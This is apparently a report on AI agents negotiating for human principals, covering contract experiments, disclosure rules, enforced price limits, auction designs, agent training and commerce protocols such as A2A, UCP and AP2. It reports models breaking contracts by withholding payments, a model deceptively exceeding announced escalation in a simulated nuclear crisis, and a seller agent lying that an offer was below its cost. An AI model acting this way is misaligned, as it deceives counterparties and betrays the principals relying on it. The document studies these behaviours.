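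In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate catering contracts in all nine pairings of customer and supplier. The contracts covered prices, deliveries and payments over 11 weeks, during which ingredients could spoil, get lost or become more expensive. The agents could add any other clause they liked, whereas Liang and Xu's supply contracts had only a quantity and a total payment.

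The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. Most of these bad contracts came from uncertainty about supplies. All nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average when supplies were predictable, but only three did in one of the two most uncertain environments.

One reason is that the agents did not write clauses for when something went wrong. Suppose a weekly delivery is worth $1,000 to the customer and costs the caterer $600, but in one week out of ten a shortage raises the cost to $1,200. A contract that requires delivery every week produces an average combined gain of $340 a week. A clause that lets the caterer skip the shortage weeks without payment raises the average to 0.9 × $400 = $360 and removes the caterer's main reason to break the contract. The agents included such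 clauses when prompted to, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep.

A simple bargaining program did better than the language models. It starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

target = w + (h − w)(1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

Here h is the opening target, w is the worst acceptable result, t is the current round, T is the last round, and β sets how quickly the program concedes. If a caterer's opening target is a profit of $100 and it will accept anything above zero, its target halfway through is $50 if β is 1, and $75 if β is 0.5. The program accepts the first offer that meets its current target, but the language models often passed over a proposal and later signed a worse one.

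### Do agents keep their word?

Sajja and Zimmermann also had the models carry out 180 ready-made contracts with a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

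Opus 5 broke the most contracts as a supplier, although it never took another user's tokens without consent in *Worse Together*. The two experiments used different prompts and reasoning settings, but a model's good conduct in one is a poor guide to its conduct in the other.

Breaking a contract was often profitable because the simulation had no courts, reputations or repeat business. A real customer that withheld the last payment could face a lawsuit costing far more than the payment. The prompt also told the models simply to maximise their own gains. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the share of broken contracts fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models' gains also fell, often substantially.

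The share of the surplus that a principal wins at signing can overstate what the principal ends up with. A caterer may negotiate an excellent price and then lose the whole gain in the final week if the client withholds the last payment. Asking for that payment in advance would protect the caterer, but it would give the caterer's own agent a reason not to deliver.

### Settling legal disputes

Research on legal disputes has focused more on simulation and mediation than on rival agents settling cases for real clients. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) recreates 330 real civil disputes with language-model agents, so researchers can change one factor at a time and see how the outcome changes. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes agents that review and draft contracts, including Rawlsian Agents, which applies fairness principles to agreements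 between two parties.

A neutral agent could offer some of the benefits of one shared agent without taking control from either side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a language model receives confidential information from two real parties and proposes a binding replacement for their deal. The replacement takes effect only if both accept, so either can keep the original terms by refusing. As with a safe Pareto improvement, the parties do not have to agree on what is fair. However, each must trust the model with information that would be valuable to the other.

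### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models from three developers play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

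Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so in 50%. Claude kept its word 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents did not adjust to this deception, although they had a record of its earlier moves.

In simulated conflicts between AI models, deadlines helped GPT-5.2 and hurt Claude. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In 95% of all games, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme than the player had chosen.

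In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Payne writes that losing models "escalated or died trying". Language models in sales usually draw the opposite complaint, that they concede too much.

The contrast probably comes more from the game than from the models. Each of these games had a winner and a loser, whereas a seller and a buyer can both gain from a deal. The leaders could make threats and announcements, but they could not sign a treaty or trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. They also did not act for a principal with stated limits, who might have preferred a modest loss to a nuclear war.

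The instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Some of what looks like a model's character therefore came from the role it was given. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and presents them as a way to study how models reason about strategy.

Even the effect of deadlines is uncertain, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. A cleaner test would run the same contract negotiation with and without a deadline, and give each agent a principal who can walk away without serious harm.

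## Can better rules for the negotiation protect the weaker side?

Rules can stop an agent from accepting a deal that harms its principal, but they do less to get that principal a fair share of the surplus. Some rules that sound protective backfire. For example, telling both agents more about each other can lead to fewer deals or a more unequal split.

### Does it help to reveal both sides' limits?

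If weak agents lose because they can't work out the other side's limit, an obvious remedy is to tell both agents everything. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They had copies of each model trade with each other in three kinds of market, and varied how much the agents knew about each other's valuations.

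Full disclosure did the most damage in a double auction, where three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit. The buyers submit bids and the sellers submit asking prices at the same time, and nobody can revise them. A program matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by valuation and the sellers by cost, while under full disclosure they also saw the exact valuations and costs.

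| Model | Share of possible gains realised, rankings only | Share realised, exact numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The matching still worked, since the group would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains if every matched pair with something to gain had traded. The trades failed because of the prices. With exact numbers, sellers running on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten bid further below their valuations.

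Suppose the seller of the desk knows that the buyer would pay $100, and the buyer knows that the seller would accept $60. The seller asks for $90 and the buyer bids $70. Each has tried to take three quarters of the surplus, so they don't trade and neither gets anything. A seller who doesn't know what the buyers would pay has more reason to fear that $90 is too high, and so to ask for less. The losses were worst in the markets with the most surplus to divide, where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a gain of 35 to 50, with valuations running from 0 to 100.

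When a buyer and a seller could exchange offers, disclosing both sides' price limits often produced more deals but a less even split of the surplus. With four messages, two GPT-5.1 agents agreed 70% of the time when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and 93.3% of the time when they knew both limits. Erdogan and colleagues scored the evenness of each deal as four times the product of the two surplus shares, so an even split scores 1 and a 70–30 split scores 0.84. The average score in completed deals fell from 0.84 without the limits disclosed to 0.24 with them disclosed, close to the score for a 94–6 split.

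Much of the advantage went to whichever agent moved first. With two messages, the first agent makes the only offer, and if it knows the other agent's limit, it can name a price just inside that limit. GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they moved first and 0.4% when they moved second. With six messages, they took 74.5% moving first and 32.6% moving second. The right to make a counteroffer therefore protects the second mover, though not with every model. Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second.

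Weaker negotiators sometimes benefited from knowing exact valuations. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, this information raised the realised gains from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna. It lowered the gains from 97.7% to 90.8% for GPT-6 Sol, which was already finding good trades and used the valuations to demand more. In markets that gave the second agent more scope to make such demands, the second GPT-6 Sol agent gained 11.1 points of the maximum surplus and the first lost 22.5. Good trades are much harder to find with ten kinds of goods, and there nine of the ten models did better with exact valuations.

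A neutral party can use exact valuations to find a good trade without giving the negotiators more to argue over. In another test, a third copy of the model proposed the trade with the largest total gain, and each side privately accepted or rejected it. With exact valuations, this mediator came close to the maximum total gain. But the researchers gave it true valuations, and real principals would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

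If only one side learns the exact numbers, the other side tends to get a worse deal. In auctions with four of the models, informing only the buyers reduced the sellers' share, and informing only the sellers increased it. A principal with a weak agent should therefore usually keep its own limit secret, whatever the other side reveals.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models from different developers. Full disclosure reduced the auction gains by 4.9 to 14.6 points in all six pairings. These results average over which model bought and which sold, so they do not show whether the weaker model's user did better or worse. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have led to more compatible prices.

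### Formal offers and enforced limits

An agent that negotiates in free text can commit its principal by accident. If a buyer's agent writes that $90 might be possible, the seller's agent may treat this as an offer. Bergemann and colleagues used separate commands for offers so that a program could read the offers. The commands also prevent such misunderstandings, because a price in a chat message has no effect.

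Formal offers make it clear what an agent has agreed to, but it can still agree to a bad deal. The Yale tournament's instructions prohibited loss-making deals and required agents to calculate their gain before committing. The software did not enforce this rule, however, so o3 could still push some sellers below their minimum.

An enforced limit closes this gap. The principal gives the limit to an ordinary program, which blocks any deal that breaks it, whatever the model decides. Erdogan and colleagues used such a check in their bargaining games, where it stopped Claude Sonnet 5 from accepting 13 loss-making deals in 270 negotiations. In 11 of these cases, the model recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. One buyer, for whom the item was worth $41.40, accepted a price of $55 just after calculating that it would lose $13.60. The model's reasoning was already correct, so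 a simple comparison in code was a more reliable safeguard than better reasoning would have been.

The check saved that buyer $13.60, but no sale took place. The seller's cost was $35, so any price between $35 and $41.40 would have benefited both, but the buyer had used the last message. Checking offers earlier would not have helped, because a check on limits does not produce a better price.

Neither safeguard stops an agent from lying. In another negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 rejected an offer of $25, saying the offer was below its cost, although its private notes show that it had calculated a profit of $2.60. The GPT-5.1 buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably above $25 and made a final offer of $26, which the seller also refused. Both agents stayed within their limits, but they missed a deal that would have benefited each of them.

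A principal can also bargain harder by setting the enforced limit tighter than the true one. With a limit of $100, an agent that conceded as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did against o3 would pay about $95 for the desk. If the buyer sets the limit at $85 and the agent gives up the same fraction of the smaller range, it pays about $82. But if the seller's minimum turns out to be $90, the buyer loses a deal worth $10. If both sides tighten their limits, there may be no price that both programs will allow.

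### Sealed offers and auctions

Another approach removes the conversation. The desk's buyer and seller each report a price to a neutral program, which applies the same midpoint rule as the double auction. Neither agent can pressure the other, pretend to be desperate or extract a secret. If both report their true limits, they split the surplus evenly.

The trouble is that each side can gain by shading its report, which means that a seller reports more than its true limit or a buyer reports less. The table shows the seller's gain and then the buyer's:

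| | Buyer reports $100 (true limit) | Buyer reports $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $60 (true limit) | $20, $20 | $5, $35 |
| Seller reports $90 | $35, $5 | $0, $0 |

If one side is honest, the other gains $15 by shading. If both shade this much, the sale fails. So an agent that always reports truthfully is as easy to exploit here as in a conversation.

How much an agent should shade its offer depends on what it expects the other side to offer. In the equilibrium described earlier, where limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, a buyer with a limit of $100 bids $75. The sellers' asking prices are spread evenly between $25 and $91.67, so the bid succeeds 75% of the time. Bidding $1 less would save 50 cents on each successful purchase, or 37.5 cents on average. It would also lose the 1.5% of sales in which the seller asks for between $74 and $75. Each of those is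 worth about $25 to the buyer, so the expected loss is also 37.5 cents. An agent that misjudges this balance and bids higher or lower earns less for its principal on average.

Neither side has a reason to shade if it can't influence the price. For example, the program could set a price from past sales, which each side then accepts or refuses. A weak agent would only need to compare that price with its limit. But a worthwhile sale fails whenever the price is above the buyer's limit or below the seller's. In the same $0 to $100 example, a fixed price of $50 captures 75% of the possible surplus on average, compared with about 84% in the sealed-offer equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule could guarantee every worthwhile sale under these conditions.

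Competition reduces shading too. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) shows that when traders know only their own valuations, the largest possible gap between a trader's bid and its true valuation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of traders on each side, so with ten times as many traders the maximum gap is roughly a tenth as large. Sealed offers should therefore protect weak agents better in a busy market for standard goods than in the sale of a single desk.

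Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions for dividing shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority time slots. They build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people bidding for resources with equal budgets. Each user would receive the same amount of virtual currency, and their agent would bid according to how much the user wanted each resource. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

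Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for a morning and an evening slot on a shared machine. The morning slot is worth 80 credits to Ann and 50 to Ben, and the evening slot is worth 20 to each. If Ann pays 40 for the morning slot and Ben gets the evening slot for free, neither envies the other. Ann gains 40 credits and Ben gains 20, while Ben would gain only 10 from the morning slot at Ann's price.

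Now suppose Ben has a weak agent that stops bidding at 10. Ann gets the morning for 10 credits, a price at which Ben would have gained 40, so the auction fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively or make better use of what they win. Equal budgets stop the rich from outbidding the poor but do not make their agents equally skilled. People without agents could also be left out. A user with several fake identities could collect several budgets unless the system checked that each account belonged to a different person.

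Work on the necessary infrastructure has begun. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes an auction platform for AI agents, modelled on the rapid auctions that sell online advertising space. Teams of agents would take part in the auctions, and the platform would track what each agent can do and how well it performs. This is only a proposed design, so it provides no evidence about whether users with weaker agents would get better results.

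### Training a firmer agent

A principal who can't change the rules can still use a better bargainer. Bergemann and colleagues tried to produce one by training two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning in which the models bargained with GPT-4.1. Each model made eight attempts for each item, and the training made the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

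The table shows the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share in tests against GPT-4.1, with the products calculated before rounding.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% × 22% = 16% | 86% × 41% = 35% | 70% × 20% = 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% × 33% = 26% | 70% × 61% = 43% | 78% × 32% = 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% × 23% = 23% | 72% × 45% = 32% | 96% × 22% = 21% |
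| 14B seller | 97% × 39% = 38% | 49% × 58% = 29% | 99% × 40% = 40% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases but usually reduced the number of deals. In three of the four combinations, the larger share more than made up for the lost deals. The 14B seller became so selective that it closed only half of its sales and earned less than before. Its buyers lost more, with their average gain falling from 59% to 21% of the available surplus.

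Imitation helped most where weak agents had done worst. For items with buyer limits in the lowest fifth, the 8B buyer's share rose from 1.8% to 31.5% against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. The buyer had apparently learned to scale its offers to each item's value, since it did not simply repeat prices from the examples.

Reinforcement learning then brought back the lost deals but wiped out the gains in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which had four parts:

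reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and the surplus share is zero if there is no deal. A desk seller with a minimum of $60 would get a surplus share of 0.025 for selling at $61 and zero for walking away, so even a poor deal above the minimum scored higher than no deal. A sale at $55, below the minimum, also scored zero. The consistency score did not penalise such losses, because it only checked whether an agent accepted or proposed something worse than an offer already rejected.

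This explains why the 8B seller started selling at a loss again. When no worthwhile deal was possible, it sold to o3-mini at a loss in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller hardly ever did so at any stage.

But the preference for closing deals does not fully explain the fall in surplus share. The average score on the last part of the reward depends on the product in the table, which fell during reinforcement learning in three of the four cases. A model that maximised this product would have kept most of what it had learned by imitation. The other parts made up 60% of the maximum reward, so the training may have favoured short, orderly negotiations over profitable ones. Negotiations that grew too long for the model's memory also scored zero, which would add to this effect.

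Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising loss-making deals, training against several opponents, and teaching models to respect their limits before rewarding them for surplus. The penalty would make walking away better than selling at $55, but it would not discourage a sale at $61. An enforced limit would already block the $55 sale, so changes to the reward are more useful if they also teach the model to hold out for a better price.

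### Which remedies can one side adopt alone?

The remedies differ in what they protect and in whose agreement they need:

| Remedy | Main protection | Main weakness | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's limit secret | Division | Can make good trades harder to find | Yes |
| Formal offers | Principal, against accidental commitments | Allows bad deals | No |
| Enforced limit | Principal's limit | Allows a very small share | Yes |
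| More chances to counteroffer | Division, for the second mover | Works poorly with some models | No |
| Sealed offers | Division, against pressure in chat | Rewards skilful shading | No |
| Price fixed in advance | Division, without needing skill | Loses worthwhile sales | No |
| Auction with equal budgets | Division of shared resources | Does not equalise skill | No |
| Neutral mediator | Total gain | Needs honest valuations | No |
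| Training a firmer agent | Division | Can destroy total gain | Yes |

An enforced limit is the easiest measure to recommend because it has little downside and works against any opponent. The other measures that one side can take alone mostly win a larger share but risk losing the deal. Another example, identified by Liang and Xu, is overstating the principal's patience in the prompt. If everyone adopts such measures, more negotiations may fail, as they did when the 14B seller became more selective.

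The remaining remedies need the other side's consent or a platform that imposes them. A principal with the stronger agent has little reason to agree to a rule that only changes how the gains are divided. It has more reason to accept a mediator that increases the total gains, or a safe Pareto improvement that makes a breakdown less harmful to both sides. A marketplace that earns a fee on each sale would also benefit if more deals closed, so it has a reason to withhold exact valuations from bidders in an auction. But it has no direct reason to care whether the desk sells for $65 or $95.

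## What do existing agent protocols settle, and what do they leave open?

Agents from rival companies can already use shared protocols to find each other, exchange messages, place an order and prove that someone authorised it. None of the five main protocols has a standard message for a counter-offer on price. Two agents can therefore haggle only in free text, and must then move the result into a checkout designed for fixed prices.

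### One order from start to finish

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. Suppose the restaurant will pay at most $200 for a delivery of tomatoes, and a supplier will accept no less than $120.

The restaurant's agent first has to find the supplier's. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025, the supplier publishes an agent card at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and what login it requires. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets the supplier sign the card, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The restaurant's agent can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the card, but not that the supplier is reliable. A2A has no global directory, so the restaurant's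 agent needs a catalogue or a list of addresses from its owner.

The agents also use A2A to talk. A quick question gets a direct reply, while a longer job becomes a task with its own identifier. The supplier's agent can update the task over several turns or pause it when it needs more information. Suppose the supplier's agent asks for $180, the restaurant's agent replies with $140, and they settle on $160. A2A delivers these messages but has no rule for which of them is a binding offer.

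The restaurant's agent finds out how many tomatoes the restaurant needs by reading the inventory system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to other agents. The supplier's agent can use MCP to look up its own stock and costs without showing them to the restaurant.

The order can go through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Each company connects to UCP once, so assistants and shops don't need a custom link for every pairing. Without it, 50 assistants and 50 retailers would need 2,500 links, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The supplier's system returns a checkout with the items, the total and an expiry time.

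OpenAI and Stripe published a rival to UCP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), in September 2025. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now names Meta as a third creator. ACP covers much the same steps as UCP, including the secure transfer of payment details. However, ACP requires sellers to apply and submit their catalogues, while UCP lets agents discover shops on their own.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies proof that the restaurant approved the purchase. Without it, UCP requires a person to confirm the order on a trusted screen.

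| Step | Protocol | Who steers it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and messages | A2A | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Access to tools and data | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Checkout | UCP | Council of ten companies, with Google as the main contributor |
| Checkout | ACP | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta |
| Proof of authority to buy and pay | AP2 | Google, with standardisation moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins |

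### How signed mandates work

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must check the agent's authority using signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the buyer approved the specific items and terms. A payment mandate shows the payment companies that the buyer approved payment for that checkout.

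Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the supplier first signs the checkout at $160. The restaurant's owner then approves it on a trusted screen that no language model controls, and the owner's side signs a mandate containing the whole checkout, including the supplier's signature. If anyone later changed $160 to $170, the signatures would no longer match. The supplier's software checks the mandate before completing the sale, and both sides get receipts.

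An owner who will be away can instead sign an open mandate, which sets limits on what the agent may buy. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and the seller and payment companies check that the order is within the limits. The agent may not use another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, so it can't use the same authority twice.

A $200 maximum price in an open mandate is enforced independently of the restaurant's own software. But whoever checks the limit has to see it. If the seller checks it, the seller learns that a restaurant paying $160 would have paid $200. The seller has already signed the price of this order, but it could ask for more next week. AP2 reduces this risk by showing each company only the limits it needs to check. The restaurant's owner can avoid the risk by approving the final price in person, or reduce it by setting a tight maximum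 for each order.

### "Negotiation" without prices

The specifications of both commerce protocols describe a process called capability negotiation, which identifies the features that both sides' software supports and does not involve bargaining.

Under the rules in UCP (2026), the seller compares its list of features with the agent's. Suppose the supplier supports checkout, discounts and delivery options, while the restaurant's agent supports checkout, discounts and loyalty points. They will use checkout and discounts, each in the newest version they share. If they share no version of checkout, they can't use discounts either, because discounts depend on checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Capability negotiation* works in a similar way, with the seller returning only the features that both support, so bargaining skill cannot affect the result under either protocol.

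UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines five operations: create, get, update, complete and cancel. The restaurant's agent can change the items or the delivery address, and the supplier's system recalculates the total, but no operation lets the agent propose a price. The supplier could get around this with a single-use discount code that lowers the price from $180 to $160. It would have to build its own link between the conversation and the discount code, since UCP requires a shop's checkout to run on ordinary, predictable software.

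UCP lets a buyer's agent lower the price by making a claim, for example that the buyer belongs to a loyalty scheme. The shop may show the member price immediately, but it must verify the claim before completing the sale, so a false claim gains the buyer nothing. If the payment card doesn't match the store card the agent claimed, the agent has to change cards or withdraw the claim. This works only for claims the shop can check, not for a claim in chat that another supplier has offered $150.

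### What two bargaining agents would still need

| Need | What the protocols provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Binding offers | A checkout signed by the seller | A signed offer from the buyer, or a duty to hold the price |
| Expiry | Time limits on checkouts and mandates | Time limits on offers made in chat |
| Counter-offers | Free text in A2A | A standard message |
| Commitments | Authority to pay for one order | Conditional or long-term promises |
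| Model disclosure | The agent's provider and software version | The model in use |
| Audit trail | Signed final terms and receipts | The conversation before them |
| Disputes | Rules for checking the evidence | A procedure and someone to decide |

A signed checkout comes closest to a binding offer. A UCP checkout expires after six hours unless the seller sets another time, but signing it does not oblige the seller to hold the price until then. Before completing a sale, the seller's software compares the signed terms with the current ones, and they won't match if the seller has since raised the total. The buyer would still have a signed record of the lower price, but contract law would determine whether it could enforce that price.

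The buyer can't start with an offer of its own. A checkout mandate can only approve terms the seller has already set, so a restaurant can't use one to promise, "We will buy at $150 if you accept by noon". An open mandate doesn't allow this either, because it authorises the restaurant's agent but contains no promise to the supplier.

Mandates suit longer agreements even less well. In an 11-week catering contract like those Sajja and Zimmermann tested, a mandate for each order would prove what the customer had agreed to buy that week, but it would not record a promise to keep ordering or a clause that lets the caterer skip a delivery during a shortage.

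A2A deliberately leaves out how an agent works internally. The card described in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* has fields for the agent's name, provider and version, but the provider may rent its model from another company, so the card may not reveal which model the agent uses. Disclosing the model would help a marketplace pair agents of similar capability, but a seller could also use the information to decide when to ask for a higher price. A user of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer in the Yale tournament, would have good reason to keep the model secret.

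The audit trail is strong for the final terms. UCP puts the data in a standard form before anyone signs it, so a bank or court can verify the signature months later even if other systems have rearranged the file. But the mandates do not include the conversation. If the supplier's agent falsely wrote that the tomatoes were organic, and the checkout said only "tomatoes", the signed record would favour the supplier. The restaurant's agent should get any important promise into the checkout before its owner signs.

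AP2 sets rules for checking mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves others to set the procedure for resolving it and decide how long companies must keep the evidence. It also does not yet cover cases where a shopping agent passes its authority to another agent, such as a specialist negotiator.

An extension to A2A could fill several of these gaps. The protocol lets an agent require the other side to support an extension before they start. It could define signed messages for offers, counter-offers, acceptances and withdrawals, each with an expiry time, and turn an accepted offer into a checkout. Much of the technology already exists, but a retailer that sells at fixed prices has little reason to adopt a bargaining extension. Adoption is more likely to start in commercial procurement, where companies already negotiate prices.

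### Offers before language models

Earlier agents did have standard messages for offers. In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group, adopted the Contract Net Interaction Protocol, based on a 1980 design by the computer scientist Reid Smith. One agent announces a task and a deadline. The others refuse or make proposals, and the first agent accepts or rejects each one. An agent whose proposal is accepted is committed to the task and must report whether it succeeded. Every message has a label such as "propose" or "accept-proposal", so software can distinguish an offer from a remark. A companion standard, the Iterated Contract Net, lets the first agent ask for revised proposals.

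The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has tested strategies for this kind of formal bargaining since 2010. In its original format, two programs exchanged offers covering every issue on a fixed list until they agreed or ran out of time. Each program had its own side's valuation of every outcome but not the other side's. The simple program that outperformed language models in the catering contracts uses a strategy from the same tradition.

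These older agents could bargain only over issues their designers had listed. Language models can propose others, such as different tomatoes or an earlier delivery, and so find gains that the older programs would miss. But an offer written in free text can be hard to tell from a hint. Free text also gives an agent new ways to pressure or deceive its opponent, which a program that reads only numbers would ignore. Separate commands for offers, like those in the Yale tournament, make offers easier to identify while keeping some of the benefits of free text.

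### Who controls the standards?

A2A now has the most neutral governance of the newer protocols. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and in August 2026 it moved to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which also manages MCP. More than 150 organisations back it, including direct competitors.

UCP remains closer to Google. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its technical council in April 2026, but PPC Land reports that Google still contributes the most and has not handed the protocol to a neutral foundation. In July, France's competition authority warned that businesses could become locked in, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held 84% of the market for AI agents.

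Few businesses have adopted UCP independently. In May 2026, a scan of more than 3 million websites found only 26 with a UCP profile. That count understates UCP's use, because retailers can sell through Google's version without hosting a profile. According to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature built on ACP, in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. The protocol continued, and a version released in April added shopping carts and order updates.

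Standards bodies started later than the companies. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which focuses on security, identity and how agents can work together. In September, the web standards body W3C and GS1, which manages product barcodes, scheduled a workshop in Zurich on shopping by people and AI agents. The agenda included MCP, UCP and ACP.

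Some Chinese companies also use A2A. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its devices, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is using it to connect to Huawei's assistant and those of other phone makers, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. These links connect Chinese companies' products, and none of the WeChat functions involves a purchase.

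A shared message format would make it easier for a Chinese buyer's agent to talk to an American seller's, but the two would also need a checkout and a payment method that both accept. UCP lets any payment company add its service, so a Chinese one could join. But so far Google has announced UCP checkout only for the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom.

### Can a business shut out a customer's agent?

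None of these protocols helps a buyer when the seller refuses to deal with the buyer's agent. The leading legal case is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon argued that Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge found Amazon's evidence strong and barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's systems (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

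A federal appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that worked differently. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

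Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, this time relying on contract law. A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, telling users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The August ruling treats the user as the one who enters the shop, but the shop's terms can still bind the user. The ruling also does not require a shop to admit every agent, so Amazon can try to block agents by technical means whatever happens in court.

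Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. UCP would solve this by requiring every request to link to the agent's profile. But a seller that can recognise an agent can also block it or treat it differently from a human customer. An agent that hides its identity keeps its access for a while but gives the seller a reason to call it an intruder.

Amazon objects to shopping agents it has not approved, not to shopping agents in general. It sits on UCP's technical council, and the checkout data for its own assistant, Alexa+, follows UCP's format. For a buyer, an agent's approval matters as much as its bargaining skill, because even a skilled agent cannot bargain with a shop that accepts only its own assistant.

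## Should negotiating agents follow common rules of conduct?

Common rules are easier to justify for honesty and authority than for how hard an agent may bargain. Tough bargaining can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, but the toughest model in the Yale tournament lost very few such deals.

### Why each principal wants a tougher agent

Suppose a deal offers a total gain of 10. Each principal chooses either a mild agent, which looks for an even split, or a tough one, which holds out for most of the gain. The table gives the first principal's average gain and then the second's:

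| | Second principal uses a mild agent | Second principal uses a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| First principal uses a mild agent | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| First principal uses a tough agent | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

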